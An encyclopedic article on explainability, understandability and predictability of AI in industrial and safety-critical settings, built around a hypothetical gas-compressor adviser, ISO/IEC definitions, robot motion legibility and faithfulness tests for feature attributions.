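# Explainability, understandability and predictability of AI in industrial and safety-critical systems

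## What the three properties mean

Explainability, understandability and predictability are properties that engineers, researchers and regulators look for in artificial intelligence (AI) systems that people must supervise or work beside. Explainability is a system's capacity to express the main factors behind its results in a form people can understand. Understandability is the degree to which a given audience can grasp how the system works or behaves. Predictability is the degree to which people or instruments can correctly anticipate its outputs or failures. A person can be given the reasons for a system's results without understanding the system, or understand it without being able to predict what it will do next.

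In a hypothetical example, a pipeline company moves gas with a large centrifugal compressor. An AI adviser reads the compressor's sensors and, every five minutes, recommends that the operator raise the load, lower it or leave it alone. The operator accepts or refuses. If she accepts too large a cut, the flow can fall so low that it reverses inside the compressor. This reversal, called surge, develops within seconds and can wreck bearings and seals. Once surge has begun, an explanation of why the adviser recommended the cut can't help the operator, though it is useful to accident investigators.

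Safety-critical systems are those whose failure can injure people or seriously damage property or the environment. Their operators often have to judge an AI output before it takes effect, because afterwards there is no time to undo it. In an overview of trustworthy AI, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC, 2020) call predictability "necessary, not just desirable" where people interact with an AI system and their safety depends on the interaction. One of the overview's examples is the collaborative robot, because people working beside it need to know where its arm will go.

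*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), written by engineers at the train maker Alstom, puts the accuracy that AI models typically aim for at 80 to 99 per cent. An adviser that issues 288 recommendations a day and is right 99 per cent of the time is wrong about three times a day, and the compressor operator would want to know which recommendations are wrong. The strictest class of railway safety function must have fewer than one hazardous failure in 100 million hours. The two figures are not directly comparable, since most wrong recommendations would do no harm, but the gap is very wide. The paper reports that railways currently use AI only where safety does not depend on it.

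### The standard definitions

The international standard for AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), treats explainability, predictability and reliability under separate headings. The *Trustworthiness characteristics matrix*, a working document of the responsible committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, reproduces the wording. The standard defines an AI system as explainable if it can express the "important factors influencing" its results in terms that humans can understand. A note adds that an explanation answers "Why?" without trying to argue that the action taken was necessarily optimal.

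The note matters because a system can correctly explain a bad recommendation. Suppose a temperature sensor on the compressor fails and reads 140 °C on a cool machine. The adviser recommends a deep cut and displays the discharge temperature of 140 °C as the reason. This explanation correctly identifies what drove the result, even though the reading is wrong and the recommendation is bad.

Predictability, in the same standard, is the property that "enables reliable assumptions by stakeholders about the output". The standard adapts this phrase from an earlier report on privacy engineering, where it concerned what people could assume about the handling of their personal data. The definition does not mention the reasons for an output. ISO/IEC also uses "prediction" for the primary output of any AI system, including a translated sentence, so a system can make excellent predictions and still be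 unpredictable.

Understandability has no entry in the committee's matrix. It is best treated as a relation between a system and an audience, since a screen that is clear to the vendor's data scientist may mean nothing to the night-shift staff. ISO/IEC has moved some way towards this view. Its newer specification, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), redefines explainability as a property that lets "a given human audience" comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour. The 2022 definition used only "humans", which leaves open whether the data scientist's comprehension is enough.

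Authors use these terms quite differently. An ISO/IEC report on software testing, which ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 lists alongside the 2022 standard, defines explainability as a "level of understanding" of how the system reached a result, which is closer to understandability as used here. Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, treat understandability as an ability of the system itself. The European aviation regulator uses a separate term, operational explainability, for explanations given to the people who use a system in operation. The 2025 specification itself refers to "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field. A more practical approach is to ask what a person who understands a system should be able to do. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists five capabilities to assess separately, including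 explaining, reasoning, predicting and challenging. A person could therefore pass on explaining but fail on predicting.

### Four situations in the control room

**Reasons the operator cannot use.** The adviser recommends a 10 per cent cut and shows a bar chart beside it. The chart is a feature attribution, an explanation that scores how much each input contributed to an output. A common method, SHAP, takes its scores from a formula of 1953 for dividing a joint gain among players. The scores add up to the output:

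$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \phi_1 + \dots + \phi_n$$

Here $f(x)$ is the recommendation, $\phi_0$ is the adviser's average recommendation and each further $\phi_i$ is the share credited to one input. If the average is a 2 per cent cut (−2) and three inputs contribute −5, −4 and +1, the recommendation is a 10 per cent cut (−10). The sum is correct, but the operator has never worked with the inputs on this chart, which are quantities that the vendor's engineers constructed, such as the variance of shaft displacement over the past 90 seconds. ISO/IEC warns in its 2025 specification that explanations that refer to a system's inner workings help developers but can be incomprehensible to end users.

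Even the developer should be careful with the chart. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues point out that SHAP is likely to give a poor picture of how the model produces its output when inputs rise and fall together. In a compressor, discharge pressure and discharge temperature do rise together.

**Understanding past outputs may not be enough to predict the next one.** The vendor replaces the chart with plain sentences. On Monday the adviser recommends a cut because the discharge temperature is high. On Tuesday, at the same temperature, it recommends no change because customers downstream need the gas. On Wednesday it recommends a higher load despite the heat because vibration has dropped. The operator understands each explanation and finds it reasonable. On Thursday the temperature and demand are high and vibration is middling, and she cannot predict what the adviser will recommend. She knows which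 factors matter, but not how much each one counts or when one outweighs another. ISO/IEC calls an explanation of a single output local and an explanation of how a model determines its outputs in general global. Even many local explanations may not provide a global one.

**Prediction without explanation.** A colleague at another station has spent two winters with an adviser that runs on a large neural network and shows no reasons for its recommendations. He has learned to expect it to recommend a cut within ten minutes whenever the outside air cools quickly, and he is right nineteen times out of twenty. Neither he nor the vendor can say why this happens. He anticipates the adviser using a mental model, a person's internal picture of how a system behaves. Designers usually hope that explanations will supply this picture, and Google PAIR's *Explainability + Trust*, a guide for product designers,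 links the right level of explanation to clear mental models of a system's capabilities and limits. This operator built his by watching the adviser. His case fits ISO/IEC's observation in the 2020 overview that people trust a system if they can infer what it does in a particular situation, even if they cannot explain why.

But his knowledge covers only the conditions and the version he has seen. If the vendor retrains the network, his mental model may go out of date without warning, and he has no explanation from which to work out what changed. ISO/IEC also notes that when a system keeps learning in service, the logic behind its decisions can change, even without a retraining visit.

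**A simple rule with an unsteady output.** Now suppose the adviser is a single rule: recommend a 10 per cent cut if the measured discharge temperature exceeds 110 °C, and otherwise recommend no change. Everyone in the control room knows the rule and could apply it by hand. The sensor, however, has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the probability of a cut at true temperature $T$ is

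$$P(\text{cut}) = \Phi\left(\frac{T - 110}{0.5}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At 108 °C a cut almost never appears (about 3 readings in 100,000). At 109.8 °C it appears on about a third of readings, and at 110 °C on half. An operator whose machine sits at 109.8 °C cannot tell what the next recommendation will be, and no better explanation would help her, because she already knows the whole rule.

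This case shows that an interpretable model can still be hard to predict. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues conclude that, for now, the only safe way to get a trustworthy explanation is to use a model that is interpretable by design, such as a decision tree or a linear regression. A one-threshold rule is about as interpretable as a model can be, and its explanations are trustworthy, but that does not make its output predictable near the threshold. An engineer might add a dead band, so that a cut begins above 110 °C and ends only below 107 °C. This stops most of the flickering and barely changes the explanation. Even without the dead band, the operator can predict that the output will flicker, and roughly how often, so whether the system is predictable depends on what its users need to anticipate.

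### Justifying and predictive explanations

The Monday-to-Wednesday sentences were justifying explanations, which gave reasons for outputs the adviser had already produced. A predictive explanation helps its reader anticipate what the system will do on other inputs. For Monday's cut it might read: "Discharge temperature is 112 °C. Below 110 °C there would be no cut. High demand cancels the cut up to 115 °C, and vibration makes no difference until it passes 7 mm/s." This takes longer to read and commits the vendor to more, since it makes claims about future cases, which anyone can check when they occur.

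The ISO/IEC documents contain the elements of this distinction but divide them slightly differently. The 2025 specification distinguishes a rationale, which identifies causes that affected a decision or can affect future ones, from a justification, which is information sufficient to choose a decision whether or not the system used it. Either counts as a reason. An adviser could therefore meet the definition of explainability by producing a plausible argument for each cut that had no connection with how it chose the cut, and the operator would learn nothing about Thursday from it. The specification also defines behavioural accuracy, which a predictive explanation needs, as the match between the outcomes an explanation leads to and the decisions the system makes.

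In its 2020 overview, ISO/IEC distinguishes explanations by purpose. Causal explanations describe how a system arrives at a result, while justificatory explanations set out the principles, facts and standards that make a decision valid. ISO/IEC observes that a causal explanation can show how the result would change if the inputs were different, which makes it useful for prediction. It also holds that information should make a person's mental model more faithful to the system, which a list of good reasons can easily fail to do.

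Explanations that justify a decision have their own use. ISO/IEC lists, among the aims of AI users, being able to justify their own actions to other people, as when a doctor tells a patient about a serious illness that an automated tool helped to diagnose. A gas customer who lost supply and an accident investigator both want to know why it happened, but they examine the decision after it has taken effect, while the operator considers it beforehand.

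### Predictability and reliability

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives the example of a delivery robot that fails to deliver a parcel, and argues that for the operator, whether anyone could have anticipated the failure matters more than whether anyone can explain it later. The paper then uses six imaginary self-driving cars to distinguish predictability from average performance. All six have an expected performance of 62.5 per cent. One car's success depends on how winding the road is and another's on how thick the fog is, so a simple curve on one variable predicts each of them well. Predicting the success of two others requires both variables. The failures of the last two follow a complex pattern or none at all.

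A car that always fails in fog is unreliable but predictable in those conditions, so its owner can leave it in the garage on foggy days. The 2022 standard defines reliability as "consistent intended behaviour and results". The word "intended" distinguishes reliability from predictability, because the car's failures in fog are consistent but not intended. The 2020 ISO/IEC overview more loosely describes a reliable system as one that produces the same outputs for the same inputs, and by that test alone the car would count as reliable.

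The less reliable system can be the better one to work with. Suppose one compressor adviser is wrong 3 per cent of the time, always when the gas is wet, and another is wrong 1 per cent of the time with no pattern. The operator can ignore the first adviser in wet gas and rely on it otherwise. She has to doubt every recommendation from the second. (This assumes that she can tell when the gas is wet and can run the machine unaided until it dries.)

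Engineers turn foreseeable failures of this kind into an operational design domain, the specified conditions under which an AI component is meant to work. The idea comes mainly from automated driving. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues give an industrial example, a model that looks for defects in photographs of welds. Experts set the acceptable image brightness, allowed the image to be rotated by up to 30 degrees either way and let the piece sit up to 5 millimetres out of place. For the first compressor adviser, the domain might exclude wet gas and require working sensors, with an alarm when conditions leave those bounds so that the operator knows when to stop relying on the adviser. But the domain doesn't help her predict the next recommendation within those bounds, including on Thursday, when the gas is dry and every sensor is working.

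## Theoretical arguments for treating the properties separately

On Thursday the compressor operator knew which factors influenced her adviser's recommendations but could not predict what it would recommend. One could say that she understood the adviser without being able to predict it, or that she did not really understand it yet. The choice depends on how understanding is defined, and researchers disagree about that.

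### Whose property is understandability?

Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, surveyed about 400 publications and criticized researchers for using "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably. They proposed treating interpretability as a passive property, the level at which a model makes sense to an observer as it stands, and explainability as an active one, covering anything the model does to clarify its internal functions. By these definitions, a short decision tree is interpretable, but putting a chart beside a neural network's output makes the network explainable at most.

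They rank understandability above both, calling it "the most essential concept" in the field. A model is understandable if a person can understand its function without an account of its internal structure. They add that understandability depends on the person's skills and goals as well as the model's clarity. Their definition of explainable AI therefore begins "Given an audience" and requires a system to produce details or reasons that make its functioning clear or easy to understand for that audience.

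Including the audience in the definition improved it but left an ambiguity. The survey first describes understandability as a characteristic of the model, and shortly afterwards as the degree to which a human can understand a decision. If the pipeline company trains its night shift for a week without changing the AI adviser, the staff will understand more, although no characteristic of the model has changed.

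Leue and colleagues adopt this vocabulary, extend it from AI to other complex software, and settle the ambiguity in favour of the system. Their definition of an explanation, derived from three earlier ones, still includes the reader. It defines an explanation as a piece of information that contributes to a representative of a target group understanding some matter, in a given context and with a given goal. One of the earlier definitions required the information to make any representative of the group understand, so the vendor's chart would not qualify if one member of the night shift failed to understand it. Under the newer definition, the chart qualifies if it contributes to her understanding. This fits how people explain things to each other over several turns, but it is a weak requirement, and Leue and colleagues propose that the definition should also require explanations to be good and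 correct.

They also allow the explaining system and the explained system to be different and to operate in different contexts. In their example, a man gives up on a smart coffee machine after several failed orders, and a phone app later notifies him about it. The machine and the app together can count as explainable even though the information came too late to help him anticipate anything.

Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, define explainability more strictly, as a process in which people reason about transparent insights into a system, using their background knowledge in a particular context, and come to understand it. If no understanding results, the system was transparent but not explainable. They give the example of a decision tree with thousands of branches, which is as open to inspection as a tree with five, but which hardly anyone would understand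 by reading it. They therefore prefer evaluations that assess what the intended audience has understood over other measures.

These definitions lead to different conclusions about the vendor's bar chart. Under Sokol and Flach's definition, the adviser is not explainable to the operator, who learned nothing from the chart, but it may be explainable to the engineer who built the inputs. Under Leue and colleagues' definition, the chart counts as an explanation for the operator if it helped her at all. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' definition could support either conclusion, because "to make its functioning clear" can describe the chart's purpose or its effect.

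"Transparency" has the same problem. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues use the word only for a model that people can understand by itself, whereas Sokol and Flach use it for an ingredient that may not produce understanding. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on military AI, uses transparency as an umbrella term whose dimensions are explainability, interpretability, understandability, predictability and reliability. If a contract says "the system shall be transparent", the buyer could be asking for any of the three.

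### Understanding as a set of abilities

A different approach is to ask what a person who understands a system can do. In *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) recommend this approach largely because experimenters can measure abilities through behaviour but cannot directly observe a person's inner grasp of a system. They sort the relevant abilities into six clusters: recognizing, assessing, predicting, intervening, explaining and designing.

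Speith and colleagues' running example is an AI system that ranks job applicants. A rejected applicant wants to understand a single output. The hiring manager, who is accountable for the choice, may need to know how the system uses information about applicants in general. A developer who wants to improve the system needs to know how the code carries out the ranking. An applicant could understand her own result well enough for her purposes and still not know enough to improve the system. Speith and colleagues conclude that the abilities that best reflect understanding vary with the context, and they decline to offer a general definition.

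This contradicts the view that understandability is an ability of the system, since here the abilities belong to people. It also fits badly with Sokol and Flach's picture of a continuous spectrum of understanding. On a spectrum, one can rank any two readers. If one operator can explain the adviser but not predict it, and her colleague can predict it but not explain it, there is no obvious way to say who understands it better. (Sokol and Flach do borrow two dimensions for their spectrum: how widely a person's understanding applies, and how accurate it is for the case at hand. Neither corresponds to the difference between these two operators.)

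*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* applies the abilities approach to people who decide whether to deploy an AI system. Its five capabilities ask the following of a decision-maker:

- **Reason:** trace why the main safety claims follow from the evidence, and identify the arguments that matter most.
- **Explain:** retell the formal argument as a coherent story in her own words, including to someone who challenges it.
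- **Predict:** say how the argument would fare if the system's boundary shifted, a piece of evidence weakened or the use changed.
- **Challenge:** produce plausible objections, and notice simplifications that carry too much weight.
- **Revise:** say how the argument would have to change to support the decision, and whether that is feasible.

The decision-maker must show these five capabilities for the safety justification, the system in its setting, the decision itself, and the choice to frame the decision that way, which makes twenty combinations. She need not master all of them herself. For each part, she states whether she can reconstruct it or is deferring to someone else, and on what grounds. She also keeps a register of what she does not understand and whether the decision depends on it. Someone who cannot follow how one evaluation works, but can say what the consequences would be if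 its result were wrong, may still understand enough to decide.

The paper proposes tests for each of the five capabilities. The decision-maker might, for example, have to defend the argument without automated assistance or deal with a plausible machine-written output that contains a logical flaw. No one has taken the tests yet, so there is no evidence that real decision-makers can have some of the capabilities without the others, or that the tests would detect this if they did. The paper also uses "predict" in an unusual sense, mostly to mean predicting what would happen to a safety argument if its assumptions changed. A manager could be good at that and bad at guessing a machine's next output.

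Researchers also disagree about whether an explanation has to be faithful, that is, whether it must accurately reflect what determined the output. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues associate explainability with an interface that is both comprehensible and an accurate proxy for the decision-maker. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, observes that explanations of opaque systems often sacrifice completeness and even realism to be interpretable, and argues that this is broadly the right approach. The paper on safety decisions tends toward the same view. It uses the philosopher Catherine Elgin's idea of a felicitous falsehood, a deliberately inaccurate picture that improves understanding by revealing a structure that would otherwise stay hidden.

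An inaccurate explanation can still help someone predict what a system will do, depending on which part is inaccurate. An explanation that gets the adviser's mechanism wrong but every threshold right would help the compressor operator more than a true explanation that omits the thresholds. An accident investigator would prefer the true explanation, even without the thresholds.

### Predictable motion and legible motion

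*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) presents a mathematical model in which two related properties can conflict. A motion is predictable if it follows the path that an observer who knows the robot's goal would consider most probable. It is legible if an observer who has seen only part of the path would consider the true goal most probable, preferably early on. Handwriting shows the same difference. People make an effort to write legibly for others, but a friend who opened your diary would expect your usual scrawl, which is predictable but less legible.

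Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, give the derivation. They assume that the observer expects the robot to be efficient, so that each path $\xi$ has a cost $C[\xi]$ in her eyes, such as its length. Costlier paths are possible but exponentially less probable:

$$P(\xi) \propto e^{-C[\xi]}$$

The most predictable path to a goal is therefore the cheapest one. For legibility they apply Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of a path given a goal into the probability of a goal given a path. If the hand started at $S$ and has reached $Q$, the probability that it is heading for goal $G$ is

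$$P(G \mid \xi_{S \to Q}) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\frac{e^{-C[\xi_{S \to Q}] - V_G(Q)}}{e^{-V_G(S)}}\,P(G)$$

Here $V_G(Q)$ is the cost of the cheapest path from $Q$ to the goal, $P(G)$ is how likely the goal seemed beforehand, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The fraction compares the cost of reaching $G$ by way of the observed path with the cost of going there directly from the start. (They reach this formula by approximating the cost as quadratic.) The legibility score of a whole motion is then the average probability of the true goal $G^*$ over its duration, with a weight $f(t)$ that favours the early moments:

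$$\text{legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int P(G^* \mid \xi_{S \to \xi(t)})\, f(t)\, dt}{\int f(t)\, dt}$$

Now put two cups on a table. The green cup is 60 cm ahead of the robot's hand and 10 cm to the right, and the red cup is 60 cm ahead and 10 cm to the left. The robot is going to take the green one. Let the cost be 0.2 per centimetre of path, and let the observer think both cups equally likely at first. The distance already travelled is the same whichever cup is the goal, and both cups are equally far from the start, so those terms cancel. Only the distances still to go, $d_{\text{red}}$ and $d_{\text{green}}$, remain:

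$$P(\text{green}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.2\,(d_{\text{red}} - d_{\text{green}})}}$$

One option is to move in a straight line to the green cup. Another is to swing out until the hand is 30 cm ahead and 20 cm to the right, then come back in. The observer's confidence that the goal is green develops as follows:

| Distance ahead of the start | Straight path | Bent path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 50% | 50% |
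| 15 cm | 55% | 70% |
| 30 cm | 65% | 90% |
| 45 cm | 83% | 94% |

The bent path is more legible than the straight one because an observer can infer the goal from it much sooner. It is also less predictable because it is longer, at 67.7 cm against 60.8 cm. An observer who already knew that the robot's goal was the green cup would consider the bent path only about a quarter as probable as the straight one ($e^{-0.2 \times 6.9} \approx 0.25$).

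The conflict comes from ambiguity, because the first part of an efficient path to the green cup is also a nearly efficient path to the red one. With only one cup on the table, there is no ambiguity, so the direct path is also the most legible. The same is true when the target stands between two other objects, because any exaggeration would point towards one of them.

Dragan and Srinivasa prove that, in a two-goal case like this one, maximising legibility alone can make a robot's motion arbitrarily unpredictable. In the cup example, if the hand swung a full metre to the right, an observer would give green a 98 per cent probability at that point, but an observer who knew the goal would consider the path about a trillion times less probable than the straight one. A real person would conclude that the robot had broken down. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit how inefficient the path can be.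 *Generating Legible Motion* (2013) reports that legibility rose significantly for novice observers within such a limit, but that beyond it the motion confused people and made them less confident about what the robot intended.

They also tested whether the conflict appears in people's responses to motion, with 432 participants recruited online. The participants watched videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a human arm reaching for one of two objects by a direct or an exaggerated path. One group imagined and drew the path they expected, then rated how well the video matched it on a seven-point scale. The direct path scored 0.8 points higher on average. Another group stopped the video as soon as they knew the goal. On a score that rewarded fast correct answers, the exaggerated path averaged 6.75 and the direct one 5.73, while random guessing would have scored about 2.5.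 The conflict did appear in the participants' responses, but both effects were small, each accounting for about 2 per cent of the variation in scores.

The prediction also failed for HERB, the only actual robot of the three. People found its exaggerated path at least as expected as its direct one. The researchers then asked five other novices how HERB would reach for the object and got five different answers. One thought the hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another expected the robot to move one joint at a time. The formula depends on what the observer thinks is efficient, and people who have never worked with a robot arm do not agree on that. Predictability therefore depends on the audience, as understandability does.

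Dragan and colleagues show that helping people to read a system's purpose can make its exact behaviour harder to anticipate, so a designer may have to choose between the two. Knowing early which cup the hand will take is itself a prediction, so in the broad sense of anticipating what a system will do, the bent path makes the end point more predictable and the route less so. A person working beside the arm may need to know the end point to avoid grabbing the same cup, or the route to keep her elbow out of the way. Legibility is also distinct from explainability, because a legible arm offers no reasons for what it does.

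### The drone in the tunnel

Diplomatic work on weapons separates the properties in a similar way. In September 2020 the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study of predictability and understandability in military AI by Arthur Holland Michel. The release that announced it, UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines* (2020), describes "significant ambiguity" about what either word means for an intelligent system. The notice for a related event, UNIDIR's *Predictability and Understandability in Military AI* (2020), reports wide agreement that autonomous systems in combat should do what their operators expect, and should do so for intelligible reasons. A weapon could meet only one of these demands, either by striking the expected target for reasons nobody can reconstruct or by striking an unexpected target and leaving a clear record of why.

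*UNIDIR New Report on the Predictability and Understandability in Military AI* summarises a study that recommends a common taxonomy and standardised metrics to grade predictability and understandability. The study also recommends assessing whether training and testing can build robust understanding of AI and "account for AI unpredictability". This wording allows that a well-understood system may remain partly unpredictable.

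Holland Michel gives the example of an autonomous drone that maps a network of tunnels. The drone may be reliable and technically predictable, but its operators cannot know what it will encounter inside, so they cannot predict exactly what it will do. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, replies that the same is true of a soldier sent into the tunnels and of a fully deterministic computer. He argues that the useful question is whether people can predict what the system will do given various inputs.

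One can separate the two kinds of prediction in a line of probability:

$$P(\text{action}) = \sum_{s} P(\text{action} \mid s)\,P(s)$$

The sum runs over the situations $s$ that the drone might meet. A good explanation of the drone improves the operator's estimate of $P(\text{action} \mid s)$, the probability of each action in a given situation, but not her estimate of $P(s)$, the probability that the drone meets that situation. Suppose the drone turns left at every fork unless the left branch is blocked, and that independent rockfalls block 30 per cent of left branches. An operator who knows this rule can predict what the drone will do at any fork if she is told whether the left branch is blocked. Without that information, her best guess for its route through ten forks is left every time, which has a $0.7^{10}$, or about 3 per cent, chance of being right.

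Wood argues that people who deploy weapons mostly need to predict what the weapons will do and can manage without explanations. Armed forces have used some autonomous weapons for decades, such as missiles that home in on radar emissions, and he thinks it is enough for users to know when these work and when they don't. He compares more opaque systems to animals in combat roles, whose handlers learn through long joint training what an animal will do without fully knowing why. In his view, explanations mainly help the engineers who design such systems and investigate their failures, though he grants that knowing why a system behaves as it does might help users learn the dos and don'ts faster.

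Wood also argues against predictive explanations as such. An explanation given before deployment would have to list every factor the system might encounter and respond to, down to lighting and angle of approach. The full list would be too long to use, and a shortened one might leave out the factor that matters. This argument is persuasive for an image classifier on a battlefield, but weaker for the compressor adviser, whose next recommendation might depend on three measured quantities and a few thresholds. Many industrial systems are of that kind. Wood's alternative requires long experience with the particular system, which can be hard to get where a plant has just installed the system or where failures are too rare for anyone to learn from.

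One of his examples, from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, shows how little an explanation can help with prediction. It consists of two heat maps of the same photograph of a dog. One marks the areas that a classifier treated as evidence for a Siberian husky, and the other marks the areas it treated as evidence for a transverse flute. The maps are so similar that someone who saw only one could not tell which answer it explained.

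### If understanding includes prediction

Every account that treats understanding as a set of abilities includes the ability to predict. One could therefore object that the properties are not separate, because someone who cannot predict a system does not understand it. The objection extends to explainability under Sokol and Flach's definition, by which a system is explainable only when people come to understand it. A system would then be explainable only when its explanations let people predict it.

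Some people may want a good explanation to enable its recipient to predict the system's other outputs, which would be a demanding standard. As a description of understanding, it excludes too much. An applicant who learns that she was rejected because of a missing certificate has understood something, even if she could not rank ten other candidates. Speith and colleagues avoid this problem by making the relevant abilities depend on context. Predicting is then one part of understanding, and a person can have it without the other parts, or the reverse.

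Thursday at the compressor is a better example of understanding without prediction than the drone or the adviser. The operator had every reading in front of her, so her ability to explain and her inability to predict concerned the same system and the same inputs. In the drone example, a defender of the objection can answer that the operator lacks knowledge of the tunnel, and predicts perfectly well once someone tells her what the drone has met. The same answer applies to the adviser whose noisy sensor sits near its threshold.

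The objection is harder to answer when the claim is that someone can predict a system without understanding it. The colleague who could foresee his adviser's cuts after two winters, without knowing the reason for them, did understand the adviser in one sense. Sokol and Flach, following earlier work on mental models, distinguish functional from structural understanding. Someone who knows that flipping a switch lights the bulb has a functional model, while someone who knows about the circuit and the heated filament has a structural one. The colleague had a functional model of his adviser. He also meets the definition of understandability given by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, which is grasping a model's function without its internal structure. If understandability covers how a system behaves as well as how it works, it overlaps with predictability partly by definition.

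Research on situation awareness, or how well operators such as pilots keep track of their surroundings, also supports treating comprehension and prediction separately. Speith and colleagues cite its standard hierarchy, in which people first perceive the elements around them, then comprehend what they mean, and finally project what will happen next. If projection always requires comprehension, people can comprehend a situation without being able to predict it, but not the reverse.

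It is reasonable to call the colleague's knowledge functional understanding, but it still differs from structural understanding in what it allows him to do. Sokol and Flach note that the functional model of the switch applies only to operating the switch, while the structural model also applies to many other electrical circuits. Similarly, the colleague's knowledge may no longer apply after the network is retrained. Predictions can also come from a model instead of a person. Researchers on Predictable AI propose training separate models to forecast a system's failures, and such a forecast can be right even when nobody on site understands either model.

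The properties are therefore separable in principle, since a single genuine case is enough to establish that, but one case does not show how often they separate. Suppose that among a thousand operators who could explain an AI adviser correctly, twenty could not predict its behaviour. An employer could test only whether operators can explain the adviser and lose little. If the number were four hundred, the same test would certify many people who could not anticipate what the adviser would do. Arguments about definitions cannot show which of these situations is real, or whether adding an explanation makes people better at predicting or makes them worse by drawing their attention to the wrong factor.

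Asking people whether they understand a system is easy but unreliable. Speith and colleagues cite experiments in which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil had people draw explanatory diagrams of everyday objects and found that they had systematically overrated their understanding. If people misjudge their understanding of everyday objects, the compressor operator may well misjudge her understanding of a neural network. To find out whether she can predict it, someone has to show her readings she has not seen before, record what she expects the adviser to recommend, and compare that with its actual recommendation.

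## Measurements made on the system without human participants

Before any operator sees the compressor adviser, engineers can alter its inputs to check whether its explanations match what it does. They can also run it on many past cases to find out whether they could have predicted, from what they knew beforehand, which recommendations would be wrong.

### Deletion tests of faithfulness

A feature attribution amounts to a claim that some inputs mattered more than others. The usual way to check the claim is to take those inputs away:

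1. Record the model's output on one case and rank the inputs by the explanation's scores.
2. Replace the highest-ranked inputs with a neutral value, such as the average reading, and record how far the output moves.
3. Repeat with more of the ranking, for example the top 5, 10, 20 and 40 per cent.
4. Do the same in random order, for comparison.

If an explanation is faithful, removing inputs in the order it ranks them changes the output much faster than removing them in random order. Suppose the adviser recommends a 10 per cent cut and its chart attributes half of the cut to discharge temperature. An engineer who replaces the temperature reading with its average should see the cut shrink to roughly 5 per cent. If it stays at 9.5 per cent, the chart is probably wrong. An insertion test instead starts from a blank input and restores the highest-ranked readings first. A faithful ranking brings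 the original output back quickly.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, ran both tests on turbofan engine data from a NASA simulator. They trained small neural networks to predict an engine's remaining useful life, the number of operating cycles left before it fails, from 30 cycles of sensor readings. They then compared three ways of scoring how much each reading mattered. Occlusion blanks out small patches of readings and records how much the prediction drops. Integrated Gradients adds up the prediction's sensitivity to each reading as the input moves from a blank one to the real one. Attention uses the weights that one type of network, the Transformer, gives to each time step. These are the results on 40 test engines:

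| Method | Change after deleting the top 20% | Remaining error with only the top 20% restored | Stability under noise | Agreement after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 35.8 cycles | 11.7 cycles | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Occlusion | 35.3 cycles | 10.7 cycles | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| Attention | 12.6 cycles | 39.1 cycles | 0.98 | not measured |

A shift of 35 cycles is large for a network whose typical error is about 16, so Integrated Gradients and occlusion found readings that the prediction depended on. Attention did much worse. It also gives every sensor the same score at a given time step, so a maintenance engineer cannot use it to decide which sensor to look at.

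The scores in the table are not fully comparable, because Nguyen and colleagues scored attention on the Transformer and the other two methods on a different type of network. The networks may account for some of the gap. The paper reports no score for a random ordering, so it is unclear whether attention's 12.6 cycles is better than chance. The test also suits occlusion, because both set readings to zero and measure how far the prediction moves. This may partly explain why occlusion moved the prediction further than Integrated Gradients did on harder data with six operating conditions (61 cycles against 42 on one set of engines, 52 against 35 on another).

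*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) compares masking inputs in the explanation's order with masking them in random order, using 30 sales series drawn at random from 174,685. Masking in the explanation's order degraded the forecasts far faster. But the effect varied widely between series, with a standard deviation about as large as its average. A vendor could therefore truthfully report that its explanations are faithful on average even when the one an operator sees is poor.

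The choice of neutral value also matters. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) treats insertion and deletion scores as sensitive to this choice and repeats its evaluation with different replacements. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) specifies three replacement rules and adds a reversed ranking as a further control, since deleting the least important inputs first should have little effect. In a compressor, discharge temperature and pressure rise together, so an average temperature combined with a very high pressure wouldn't occur in a real machine, and the adviser's response to it may reveal little about how it behaves on real readings. If the pressure carries the same information as the temperature, deleting the temperature may also barely change the recommendation, even though the adviser was using it.

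Researchers haven't settled on one measure of faithfulness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several that are not equivalent. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the prediction when the highest-scoring features are removed, and sufficiency is the drop when only those features are kept. Another measure checks whether the scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline output. SHAP's scores do so by construction, so it passes this check even when linked inputs make its explanation of the model misleading. Buyers therefore need to know which measure a vendor used to call an explanation "faithful".

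### Stability and randomisation checks

An operator would have trouble using an explanation that changed completely whenever a sensor reading changed slightly. An engineer can measure stability by adding a little noise to the inputs, recomputing the explanation and comparing the two rankings. Nguyen and colleagues added noise equal to 5 per cent of each sensor's normal variation and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when the order is identical and near 0 when the orders are unrelated. All three methods scored about 0.98.

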